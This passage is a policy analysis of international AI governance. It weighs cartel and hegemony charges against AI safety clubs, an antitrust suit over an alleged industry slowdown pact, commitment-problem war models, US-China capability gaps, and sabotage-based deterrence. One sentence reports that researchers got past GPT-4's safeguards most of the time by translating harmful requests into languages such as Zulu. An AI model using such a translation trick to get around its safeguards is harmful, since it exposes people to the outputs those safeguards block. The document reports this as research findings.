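Bremmer and Suleyman made an exception for China, writing that its government has "integrated its tech companies into the fabric of the state". Chinese developers are still real businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and competes hard with Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. But Chinese developers have far less protection against their government than Anthropic had in its dispute with the Defense Department. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. A 2017 law also requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

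If Chinese and American developers each had a vote, the Chinese companies would probably vote with Beijing, but the American companies would not always vote with Washington. The ILO met this problem when the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954 and sent factory managers as its employers' delegates. Western employers protested that these men were in effect government officials, but the conference seated them. In his 1975 letter giving notice that the United States would leave, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger listed the weakening of the ILO's system of separate government, employer and worker delegates among the American complaints. The United States left in 1977 and returned in 1980.

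Signing promises is easier, because a signatory commits only itself. Zhipu signed safety commitments in Seoul, and in December 2024 a group of 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made similar ones through a Chinese industry association. Foreigners would still need a way to check that the companies keep these commitments. Beijing is unlikely to let an American organisation work inside a Chinese laboratory, and a Chinese evaluator would answer to the same authorities as the company. Since January 2025, Washington has also kept Zhipu on a trade blacklist that limits the technology Americans can supply to it, which could complicate even a joint test of its models.

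Developers from both countries could more easily serve as experts within their governments' delegations. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing will need people who can explain at short notice why a model behaved as it did, and most of those people work for the company that built it.

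## The charges of cartel and disguised hegemony

When companies and governments agree to restrict frontier AI, customers and excluded competitors may call the group a cartel that protects its members from competition. Other governments may call it disguised hegemony, in which one leading state writes the rules and presents them as cooperation. Either charge can be true without the other. For example, a club that sold chips at cost to any state meeting its safety standard would not be a cartel, but it would be hegemonic if one government wrote that standard and could change it alone.

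### How a limit raises prices

A cartel profits by restricting supply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each unit of a product costs 40 to make, and buyers take one more unit each time the price falls by 1 from 100. Competing producers undercut one another until the price is 40, and they sell 60 units for no extra profit. If they agree to make only 30 units, the price rises to 70 and they earn 900 in extra profit. Buyers lose 1,350, of which 900 goes to the producers and 450 is the benefit buyers would have gained from the 30 units no longer sold.

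Suppose each unit also harms people who neither make nor buy it, as an AI accident might. The last two columns of the table show the total gain to buyers and producers minus that harm.

| Units sold | Price | Producers' profit | Net gain if each unit does harm of 30 | Net gain if each unit does harm of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (competition) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 250 | 1,250 |
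| 30 (cartel) | 70 | 900 | 450 | 1,050 |

The cartel's limit is also the best one for society if the harm is 30 a unit, but it is worse than no limit if the harm is only 10. The producers earn 900 from it in both cases, so they have a reason to believe the higher estimate, and they may believe it sincerely.

Under an agreement among frontier developers to limit how fast their models improve, subscribers would pay the same monthly fee for a product that got better more slowly. The developers would also save money. Each spends heavily on training partly because the others do, so if they all agreed to spend less, none would fall behind.

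Measures that make a safety agreement reliable can also make a cartel stable. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that colluding firms struggle most with detecting members who secretly cheat. Evaluators working inside every laboratory, as Amodei's pacing essay proposes, would catch a company that trained a dangerous model in secret, but they could also catch one that was only competing harder than the other members wanted. A ban on unlicensed training would likewise keep out low-priced newcomers along with reckless ones.

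Governments have already treated agreements to hold back technology as collusion. In 1969 the US government accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete on pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

American law gives little weight to the fact that those agreements made cars dirtier while an AI slowdown is supposed to make models safer. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that nobody can defend a restraint of trade by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

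### Four tests

Since a safety rule and a cartel can set the same limit, outsiders have to look at how the group runs it.

| Test | Points to a safety rule | Points to a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Any producer that meets the standard, on the same terms as existing ones | Existing producers decide, or the standard demands something only they have |
| Who sets the limit | Someone with no stake in the producers' profits | The producers |
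| Who keeps the gains | The public, through taxes, lower prices or shared access | The producers |
| Whether outsiders can audit it | They can see the limit, the evidence for it and the refusals | Members keep these to themselves |

No single test settles these charges. OPEC has admitted new members because each producer that accepts a quota strengthens the cartel. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. Anyone could join the association, and its purpose was safety, but the vote hurt a cheaper competitor. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law.

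### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026), they rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade, and want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. They call their loss a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning they pay the same fee for less improvement than competition would have delivered.

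The subscribers allege that the companies made the agreement in public. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei published his essay on 12 September and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each endorsed its proposals the same day. Three days later, OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The subscribers also point to a July statement in which senior staff from several laboratories described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

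The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They argue that companies may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they also do not claim the safety fears are fake. This fits the example above, in which a limit can be profitable for people who honestly believe in the danger.

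If the companies did agree, the arrangement would fail two of the tests. They chose the pace themselves, and they would keep whatever they saved on development while subscribers paid the same fee. It would do better on auditing if every company admitted the embedded evaluators. It also leaves entry open, since nothing stops Mistral or a Chinese developer from training faster. A cartel with open entry is weak because dissatisfied customers can switch.

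The subscribers first have to prove an agreement. Competitors may lawfully make the same choice if each makes it independently, and praising an essay on social media is not clearly a promise. The subscribers also concede that, because development takes months, the alleged slowdown has not yet affected any product. Anthropic released a new public model in November.

Levine reports that by 3 October the four companies had received the complaint but had not responded. No judge had by then certified the case as a class action, which would let the four plaintiffs represent other subscribers. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. No ruling on the merits had become public by early December.

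### The request for a waiver

Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, but the company also asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown might break the law, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*. The subscribers argue that these requests show the companies knew the risk and went ahead. The requests are weak evidence of guilt, because careful lawyers also ask such questions about lawful plans.

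According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies made a much larger request, approaching Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

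Allowing AI companies to coordinate a slowdown carries more risk of collusion than allowing them to discuss safety. Sharing a test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon does not limit any company's output, and newcomers can use the test too. But if companies share release dates or agree on a maximum size for training runs, each learns enough about its rivals' plans to hold back without fear of falling behind.

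The FTC and the Justice Department are rewriting their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to protect joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) also wanted protection for shared evaluations and warnings about misuse, but said that exchanging plans for future output and innovation should remain "highly suspect". The firm invests in AI start-ups, which a slowdown could hurt, but the distinction it draws is sound. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) favours changing antitrust policy to allow safety cooperation such as joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources.

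In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. Most of the anonymous answers in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One expert preferred that the government regulate AI before release, because the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives. Another warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A third doubted that, after the engineers' case, agencies could weigh safety against lost competition at all. The panel is too small and selective to represent the profession, but its members disagreed less than the public argument over the waiver might suggest.

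Several of them recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a plan. The letter does not stop private lawsuits, so a developer with millions of subscribers could still face triple damages. Under a 1984 law, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture risk paying only actual damages. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate implies (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

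These routes suit shared testing better than an agreement to slow down. If companies want a common pace, a public regulator should set it, because it would have no profit to protect.

### The nuclear suppliers

States that restrict supply rarely have to defend themselves in court. In 1981 an American appeals court refused to decide a trade union's antitrust suit against OPEC, because a ruling would have meant judging other governments' oil policies. Countries that thought the Nuclear Suppliers Group was a cartel had to argue their case in diplomatic meetings.

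The cartel charge against nuclear exporters rested on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises its members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. Developing countries had agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return, and they expected to buy what they needed. But the exporters met privately in London and agreed on conditions that the treaty did not contain. Many developing countries saw this as a breach of the bargain. In 1980 the International Atomic Energy Agency set up a committee to find terms that buyers and sellers could both accept, but it gave up in 1987 without agreement.

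The Nuclear Suppliers Group clearly fails the test of who sets the limit, because the exporters write the guidelines. Its record on entry is mixed. Argentina, South Africa and Brazil, all once targets of its restrictions, joined in the 1990s. But members admit newcomers by consensus, so any one of them can keep an applicant out, and China has blocked India's application since 2016.

The gains are harder to judge. In 1975 West Germany won a large reactor order from Brazil by offering enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can also produce material for bombs. The United States would not sell this technology, so American reactor makers stood to benefit from guidelines that discouraged such offers. But other members lost business, as France did when it abandoned the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1978.

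Uranium producers ran a real cartel in the same period. From 1972, producers from Australia, Canada, France and South Africa, supported by several of their governments, set minimum prices and divided up customers. When American investigators asked for documents, Canada made it illegal to disclose them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, published in 1978, do not mention prices or market shares, though members still keep their discussions and export refusals confidential. The group therefore looks like a safety arrangement run by the sellers, and the critics' complaint about how the exporters made the rules is stronger than their complaint about profit.

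A club that restricted AI chips would probably not raise chipmakers' profits. Nvidia has lobbied against American limits on its sales to China, which it would have little reason to do if the limits made it more money. AI developers in member states would gain more than chipmakers, because they would face fewer competitors with good hardware. Letting outsiders rent computing power on published terms could weaken the suspicion that the club exists to protect those developers.

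### When one state's policy becomes everyone's rule

The hegemony charge is about who makes the rules, regardless of profits. Suppose one state controls a technology that others cannot replace. It decides who may buy it based on its own security interests, asks its partners to apply the same list, and uses their dependence on the technology to pressure them if they hesitate. Outsiders then have to follow rules they never negotiated, and a new government in the leading state can change those rules.

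Since October 2022, American chip controls have covered certain advanced chips made abroad for China if the manufacturer uses American software or equipment. A factory in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence to fill a Chinese order. A club that adopted the American list as its own standard would turn that national policy into an international rule.

The Indian legal scholar B. S. Chimni argued in *International Institutions Today* (2004) that a network of international bodies was becoming an "imperial global state" that serves powerful countries and transnational business at the expense of poor countries. The South Korean economist Ha-Joon Chang argued in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) that Britain and the United States grew rich behind tariffs and subsidies and later pressed poorer countries to give them up. Similarly, today's leading AI companies trained their early models without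 a licence, but later companies in other countries might need one.

In a 1998 Foreign Affairs article, Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, condemned the nuclear order as "nuclear apartheid". Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the BRICS summit in July 2025 that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries. China makes a similar charge against exclusive groups. Small states have resented great-power management since at least 1815.

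Chimni's argument covers so many institutions that it gives a government little help in deciding which to join. Chang's argument fits limits on chips well, but limits on dangerous releases less well, because these would first constrain the companies at the frontier. India later accepted an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules and then applied to join the group, which complicates Singh's argument because it suggests that India objected to its own rank at least as much as to the hierarchy.

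India's experience with supercomputers gives the critics a stronger case. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell it a top-range Cray, fearing military use, and supplied a weaker one for weather forecasting. India set up its own research centre, which completed a supercomputer in 1991. The American fear was reasonable, since India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and would test weapons in 1998. But scientists with no part in weapons work went without a useful machine, and the United States lost some of its leverage.

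### What outsiders gain

Defenders of a club led by one state answer that an unequal order may be better than none. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the depression of the 1930s was so severe partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. Similarly, if Washington set no rules for frontier models, nobody else could do so quickly. But almost any order looks good compared with chaos, so outsiders can reasonably ask for better terms that the leader could easily have offered, such as notice before it cuts off access.

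A club can also admit more members later. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with 23 members in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has 166. Newcomers usually have to accept rules that others wrote, and China negotiated for 15 years before it joined in 2001. Waiting would hurt applicants more in AI, because early members would use the time to accumulate chips and models. Founders could reduce this harm by publishing the entry terms at the start and giving no single member a veto over applicants.

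The best reply to these charges is that outsiders benefit from safety work they did not fund, but how much they benefit depends on which dangers the members test for. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, compared with less than 1% in English. A club that tested mainly in its members' languages would leave many outsiders less protected.

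The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how a restrictive agreement can come to serve states that did not found it. Members agreed to cut chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to stop trading them with countries outside the treaty. China and India stayed out until the richer members agreed in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, through a fund that rich and poor countries govern in equal numbers. Both then joined, and every UN member has since ratified the treaty. DuPont profited from selling substitutes, but scientists in any country could measure the ozone layer and check whether the restrictions were necessary.

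Researchers could judge an AI club in a similar way, by how soon it warned non-members of a dangerous flaw after warning its members. If it published its refusals, they could compare its treatment of an ally and a non-ally with equally good safety records. They could also look for rules it had changed because outsiders objected. The US order of June 2026 would count against an American-led club, since it cut off allies and rivals alike. Project Glasswing's extension abroad would count in its favour, though Anthropic decides who takes part. The most convincing evidence would be an action against the leader's own interests, such as an American decision to delay an American model because a non-member had reported a danger in it.

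## Whether a concert survives rapid shifts in capability

The balance of power may change after governments sign an agreement. When Prussia became too powerful for its place in the Concert of Europe in the 1860s, it redrew Germany's borders through war. Frontier AI could change the balance faster than Prussian industry did. An agreement that suits every member at signing could fail because one of them expects to be much stronger or weaker a year later.

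### The commitment problem

War is expensive, so two governments that agree about who would win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, found essentially two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. Each side may hide or exaggerate its strength, which leads them to misjudge the likely result of a war. Or they may judge it correctly but still fail to settle because nobody above them can make either side keep its word later, which is known as the commitment problem.

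Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thought that scholars had focused too much on hidden information, which explains long wars poorly. He argued that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, explains several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately.

Suppose two states, A and B, divide 100 between them in each of two periods. Either can start a war, in which each side loses 10 once and the winner takes the full 100 in each period from then on. A would win with a probability of 0.7 in the first period but 0.3 in the second, because B is growing stronger.

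If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10, or 130. If A keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole 100 in the first period. In the second period, B has to offer only enough to stop A from fighting, which is 0.3 × 100 − 10, or 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to A, so A fights now.

War leaves 180 to share instead of 200, and B can expect only 50 of it. Both sides would do better under any division that gave A between 130 and 150 over the two periods. But B would then have to hand over at least 30 in the second period, when A could no longer extract more than 20. The deal fails because A has no reason to expect B to hand over the remaining 10, even though B would gladly promise it.

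If A's later chance of winning is 0.5, B will have to offer 40, so peace is worth up to 140 to A, and A has no reason to fight. With these numbers, peace holds as long as A's later chance is at least 0.4.

That threshold depends on how long the prize lasts. The table uses the same costs and assumes that A's chance changes only once, after the first period.

| Periods with 100 to divide | Later chance needed for peace if A's chance now is 0.7 | Later chance needed for peace if A's chance now is 0.4 |
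|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | Any |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Over two periods, B can always keep an opponent with only a 0.4 chance of winning a war from fighting, by giving it everything at stake in the first period. Over ten periods, that concession can be too small, and even the weaker state will fight if it expects its chance to fall below a third. If advanced AI will settle the balance of power for decades, as some people think, the game has many periods, and a modest shift in power is enough to ruin a deal.

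History only partly supports the mechanism. In 1914 several German generals wanted war before Russia finished a military programme they expected it to complete by 1917. But the United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, and American intelligence overestimated how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

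### What "fighting" means for AI

In an AI agreement, fighting means any step a state takes, at a loss to itself, to abandon the bargain and secure its position while it still can. The mildest is to leave the agreement and resume unrestricted development. The state then loses warnings, test results and the others' restraint, and again faces the risk of a race.

A state can also cut off another's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, the world's total stock doubles in about the same time, so a country that could buy no chips would lose half its share in about nine months, although its old chips would still work. Governments can also act quickly against models. In June, besides its order on Anthropic's models, the US government stopped OpenAI from publicly releasing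 GPT-5.6. Winter-Levy and his co-authors report that it later lifted the restriction.

Sabotage is the most drastic step short of open war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

The Iranian case points to a weakness in the comparison. In the model, the winner of a war keeps everything, but most steps against an AI project only delay it. A state has less reason to accept losses for a delay than for a victory, unless the delay covers the months in which its rival would have become too strong to stop.

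Concessions can also shift power themselves. Powell's mechanism covers such cases, and he gives the example of Czechoslovakia at the Munich conference of 1938, where giving Germany what it demanded also made it stronger in the next dispute. If the United States sold China advanced chips in return for safety rules, China would likewise be better placed to ignore the rules later, so Washington would hesitate to accept even terms that both governments thought fair.

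### How fast the balance has moved

Estimates of the gap in AI capability between the United States and China differ partly because some measure it in months and others in percentage points. Measured in months, the gap has been fairly stable, at around the seven or eight months that Epoch AI and CAISI estimated. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched an American model only four months older.

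In percentage terms, China's AI gap with the US appears to have nearly closed. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported figures from the research service Bloomberg Intelligence that put the gap at 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June. By October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%.

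Gaps between models' percentage scores shrink when tests become easy for all of them. On one set of school mathematics problems in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On the private test of rewriting software tools, they scored 42% and 78%. An average over many easy tests would make the two models look almost equal.

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how first impressions of a model can mislead a government. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular public ranking, and suggested that the American lead might be gone. A week later, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The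 best American models turned an average of 20 into attacks that took control of the program, while K3 managed none. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire summarised the result as a lag of about six months in hacking. The test covered one field and its results were preliminary, but a government that had abandoned an agreement because of the ranking would have acted on a mistaken impression.

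The gap may be narrowing slowly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an estimate by the British institute that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Chip controls and American efforts to stop distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) tend to widen it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

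The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Epoch AI's index of capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A seven-month lead was about 3.5 points at the slower pace and is about 8 at the faster one.

The current gap between American and Chinese models is less useful for judging an agreement to slow down than it seems. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if American companies held back. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar routes. If the American part is large, an American slowdown would slow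 China too, and the United States would risk less by agreeing to one. Nobody has good measurements of either part.

Change has been less regular inside the leading companies. Developers first train a model to predict text, before teaching it to reason or follow instructions, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, using samples of its own code that the models had not trained on. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluator METR that the loss, a logarithmic measure, had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

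This change was measured in one company's models, and its cause is disputed. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep rise reflects OpenAI catching up and will flatten again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same despite being nearly three years apart. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that its test sample was small.

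Broader measures also suggest that companies speed up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that continued into late 2026, notes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. The writer suspects that large-scale training in reasoning caused both speedups and that Anthropic adopted it later.

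A concert has to survive sudden jumps in AI capability, because a single jump can destabilize an agreement as much as a lasting acceleration can. If gw is right, OpenAI had good ideas that it had not yet applied, and a rival government would have seen little sign of them until the new models appeared.

### What forecasters expect

The claim that one country will soon pull away rests on forecasts about AI that improves AI, not on the measurements. The most discussed of these forecasts is *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published in November for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was already making progress 1.7 times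 as fast as it would otherwise have been.

From this they forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather keep such a system than its whole human research staff. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their separate methods produced dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

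The forecast depends on METR's estimate, which has a wide range and includes a guess about causes. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. A surprise in this direction is a reason to take the risk seriously and to expect further large revisions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

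Such an acceleration could more than double the leader's lead. Suppose the follower needs seven months to reach the leader's present level. If the leader progresses 1.7 times as fast for a year while the follower keeps its old pace, the follower will then need more than 15 months to reach the leader's new level. But the follower may speed up too, because it can use open-weight models for research and copy published methods. Lifland and colleagues also expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Theft would shorten the lead and so reduce what the leader could gain by breaking an agreement.

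### Sabotage as a deterrent

When one state suddenly gains a lead, it may be tempted to abandon an agreement that now restrains it more than it protects it, and its followers may be tempted to act before the lead becomes permanent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the followers' temptation to act early could keep the peace.

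Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to building AI far more capable than people threatens its rivals. If it keeps control of the system, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, they may share in the catastrophe. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop it. They could begin with espionage, then corrupt a training run, attack the power stations or cooling systems that serve a data centre and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A state that expects this should not try for sudden dominance. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make it stable by stating how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and accepting inspections.

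*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, treats the same threat as a danger. It applies Fearon's two mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

In the worked case, if B's strength grows until A's later chance of winning is 0.3, A attacks and B expects 50. If B stops growing when A's later chance is 0.4, A can accept peace in return for 130, and B keeps 70. The threat of war gives B, the rising state, a reason to limit its growth, which is the result Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for. War follows if B cannot stop, or cannot convince A that it has.

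AI makes both conditions hard to meet. Outsiders cannot see improvements in training methods, and they learned how steeply OpenAI's pretraining had improved only because the company chose to publish the data. A saboteur must also act before the rival succeeds, and so must guess how close the rival is, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has already happened. In a 2025 RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the nuclear comparison.

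A government that knew it would be a target could spread its computing over many sites, bury it or hide it. Iraq responded to Israel's 1981 bombing of its Osirak reactor by expanding a secret weapons programme. The threat of attack is a more convincing deterrent against a huge, public bid for superintelligence than against an ordinary company that makes an unexpected discovery in buildings it already owns.

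### Uncertainty and fear as reasons to cooperate

Rapid change can also make cooperation more attractive, as long as nobody knows whom it will favour. Suppose A's later chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. B will then have to offer 20 or 60, an average of 40, and peace is worth up to 140 to A. A has no reason to fight, even though it may turn out to be the weaker side. If A's spies learned that the chance would be 0.3, it would attack.

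Governments that dislike risk have a further reason to agree. Suppose the leader in AI will get 80 and the follower 20, and each of two states is equally likely to lead. If each state values its share in proportion to the square root, so that a loss matters more than an equal gain, the gamble is worth as much to it as a certain 45. Both would do better with a contract that gave each 50, even if running it took a little less than 5 from each.

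The insurance has to be in place before anyone knows who won, and the winner then has to give up 30 that it could keep. A promise to share later therefore has the same commitment problem. The United States also has less reason to want insurance than the example assumes, since it already leads in both models and chips. It is less certain which American company will lead than which of the two countries will, because the companies overtake one another.

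Leaders have another reason for restraint if they fear that they could not control the system they are racing to build. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues this formally. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states rationally pursue their own security. These assumptions could justify a race, but the paper concludes from them that a race would raise the risks of war, of losing control and of undermining liberal democracy. It describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to.

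A simple game with illustrative payoffs makes the condition exact. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 4. If only one races, the state that holds back gets 0, and the state that races gets 12 if it keeps control of its system and 0 if it does not.

| Chance of losing control | Value of racing alone | How sure a state must be that the other will hold back |
|---|---|---|
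| None | 12 | No amount of confidence is enough |
| One in three | 8 | 67% |
| One in two | 6 | 50% |
| Two in three | 4 | 40% |

A leader who puts the danger below one in six will race even against a fully trusted rival. President Trump, who calls such fears a conspiracy, is presumably near the top row. A lead also changes the payoffs. If a breakthrough raised the prize for racing alone from 12 to 18, racing would be worth 12 even with a one-in-three chance of losing control, and the leading state would abandon an agreement worth 10.

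Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) models a contest over who controls the development of artificial general intelligence and proves conditions under which cooperation can last. Young proposes that developers register projects in advance, share technical facilities and face automatic penalties. The model's central assumption is that shared safety work becomes more valuable as more participants join, so that staying is better than leaving once the group is large enough. This is reasonable for test methods and warnings about flaws. It is weaker when one member is far ahead, because the others' safety research may then concern models much less capable than the leader's.

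Both models concern willingness to cooperate in general and leave out much that governments face, such as elections, companies with their own interests and officials who misread the evidence. They are useful mainly for showing which belief an agreement depends on. In the small game, that belief is the leader's estimate of the danger, which a public accident could change faster than any negotiation.

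### Verification

Verification does not solve a commitment problem by itself. In the worked case, A knows exactly what B will do in the second period and fights because of it. Inspection can still help by exposing a shift of power before it happens. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces research by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that shifts large and fast enough to cause war usually come from a state's own decision to arm, for example by building nuclear weapons. If rivals can see the programme early, the threat of attack may deter it. The danger of war is greater when they cannot tell whether a programme exists, as in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

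For AI, inspectors would need access not only to data centres but also to a company's most valuable secrets, namely which training methods it uses and how much of its research AI does. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing covers accidents and would not provide this information.

More information can also do harm. In one version of the example, A kept the peace only because it did not know it would fall behind. A neutral body could reduce this danger by receiving the detailed results and telling members only whether someone had crossed an agreed limit, but members would then have to trust its staff and computer security.

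### Limits tied to capability

A limit addresses the problem more directly by stopping the balance from moving too far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a version for companies when he published the loss data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this version. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and no company would cross a limit until it had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

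Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that difference equals more than 18 months of progress. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and give them time to find better training methods.

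Mowshowitz adds that companies split text into units differently and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it would miss efficiency gains, which a METR researcher he quotes considers a very large part of the recent acceleration. A workable limit would therefore need several measures, including direct tests of dangerous abilities, and the parties would have to revise them as models improved.

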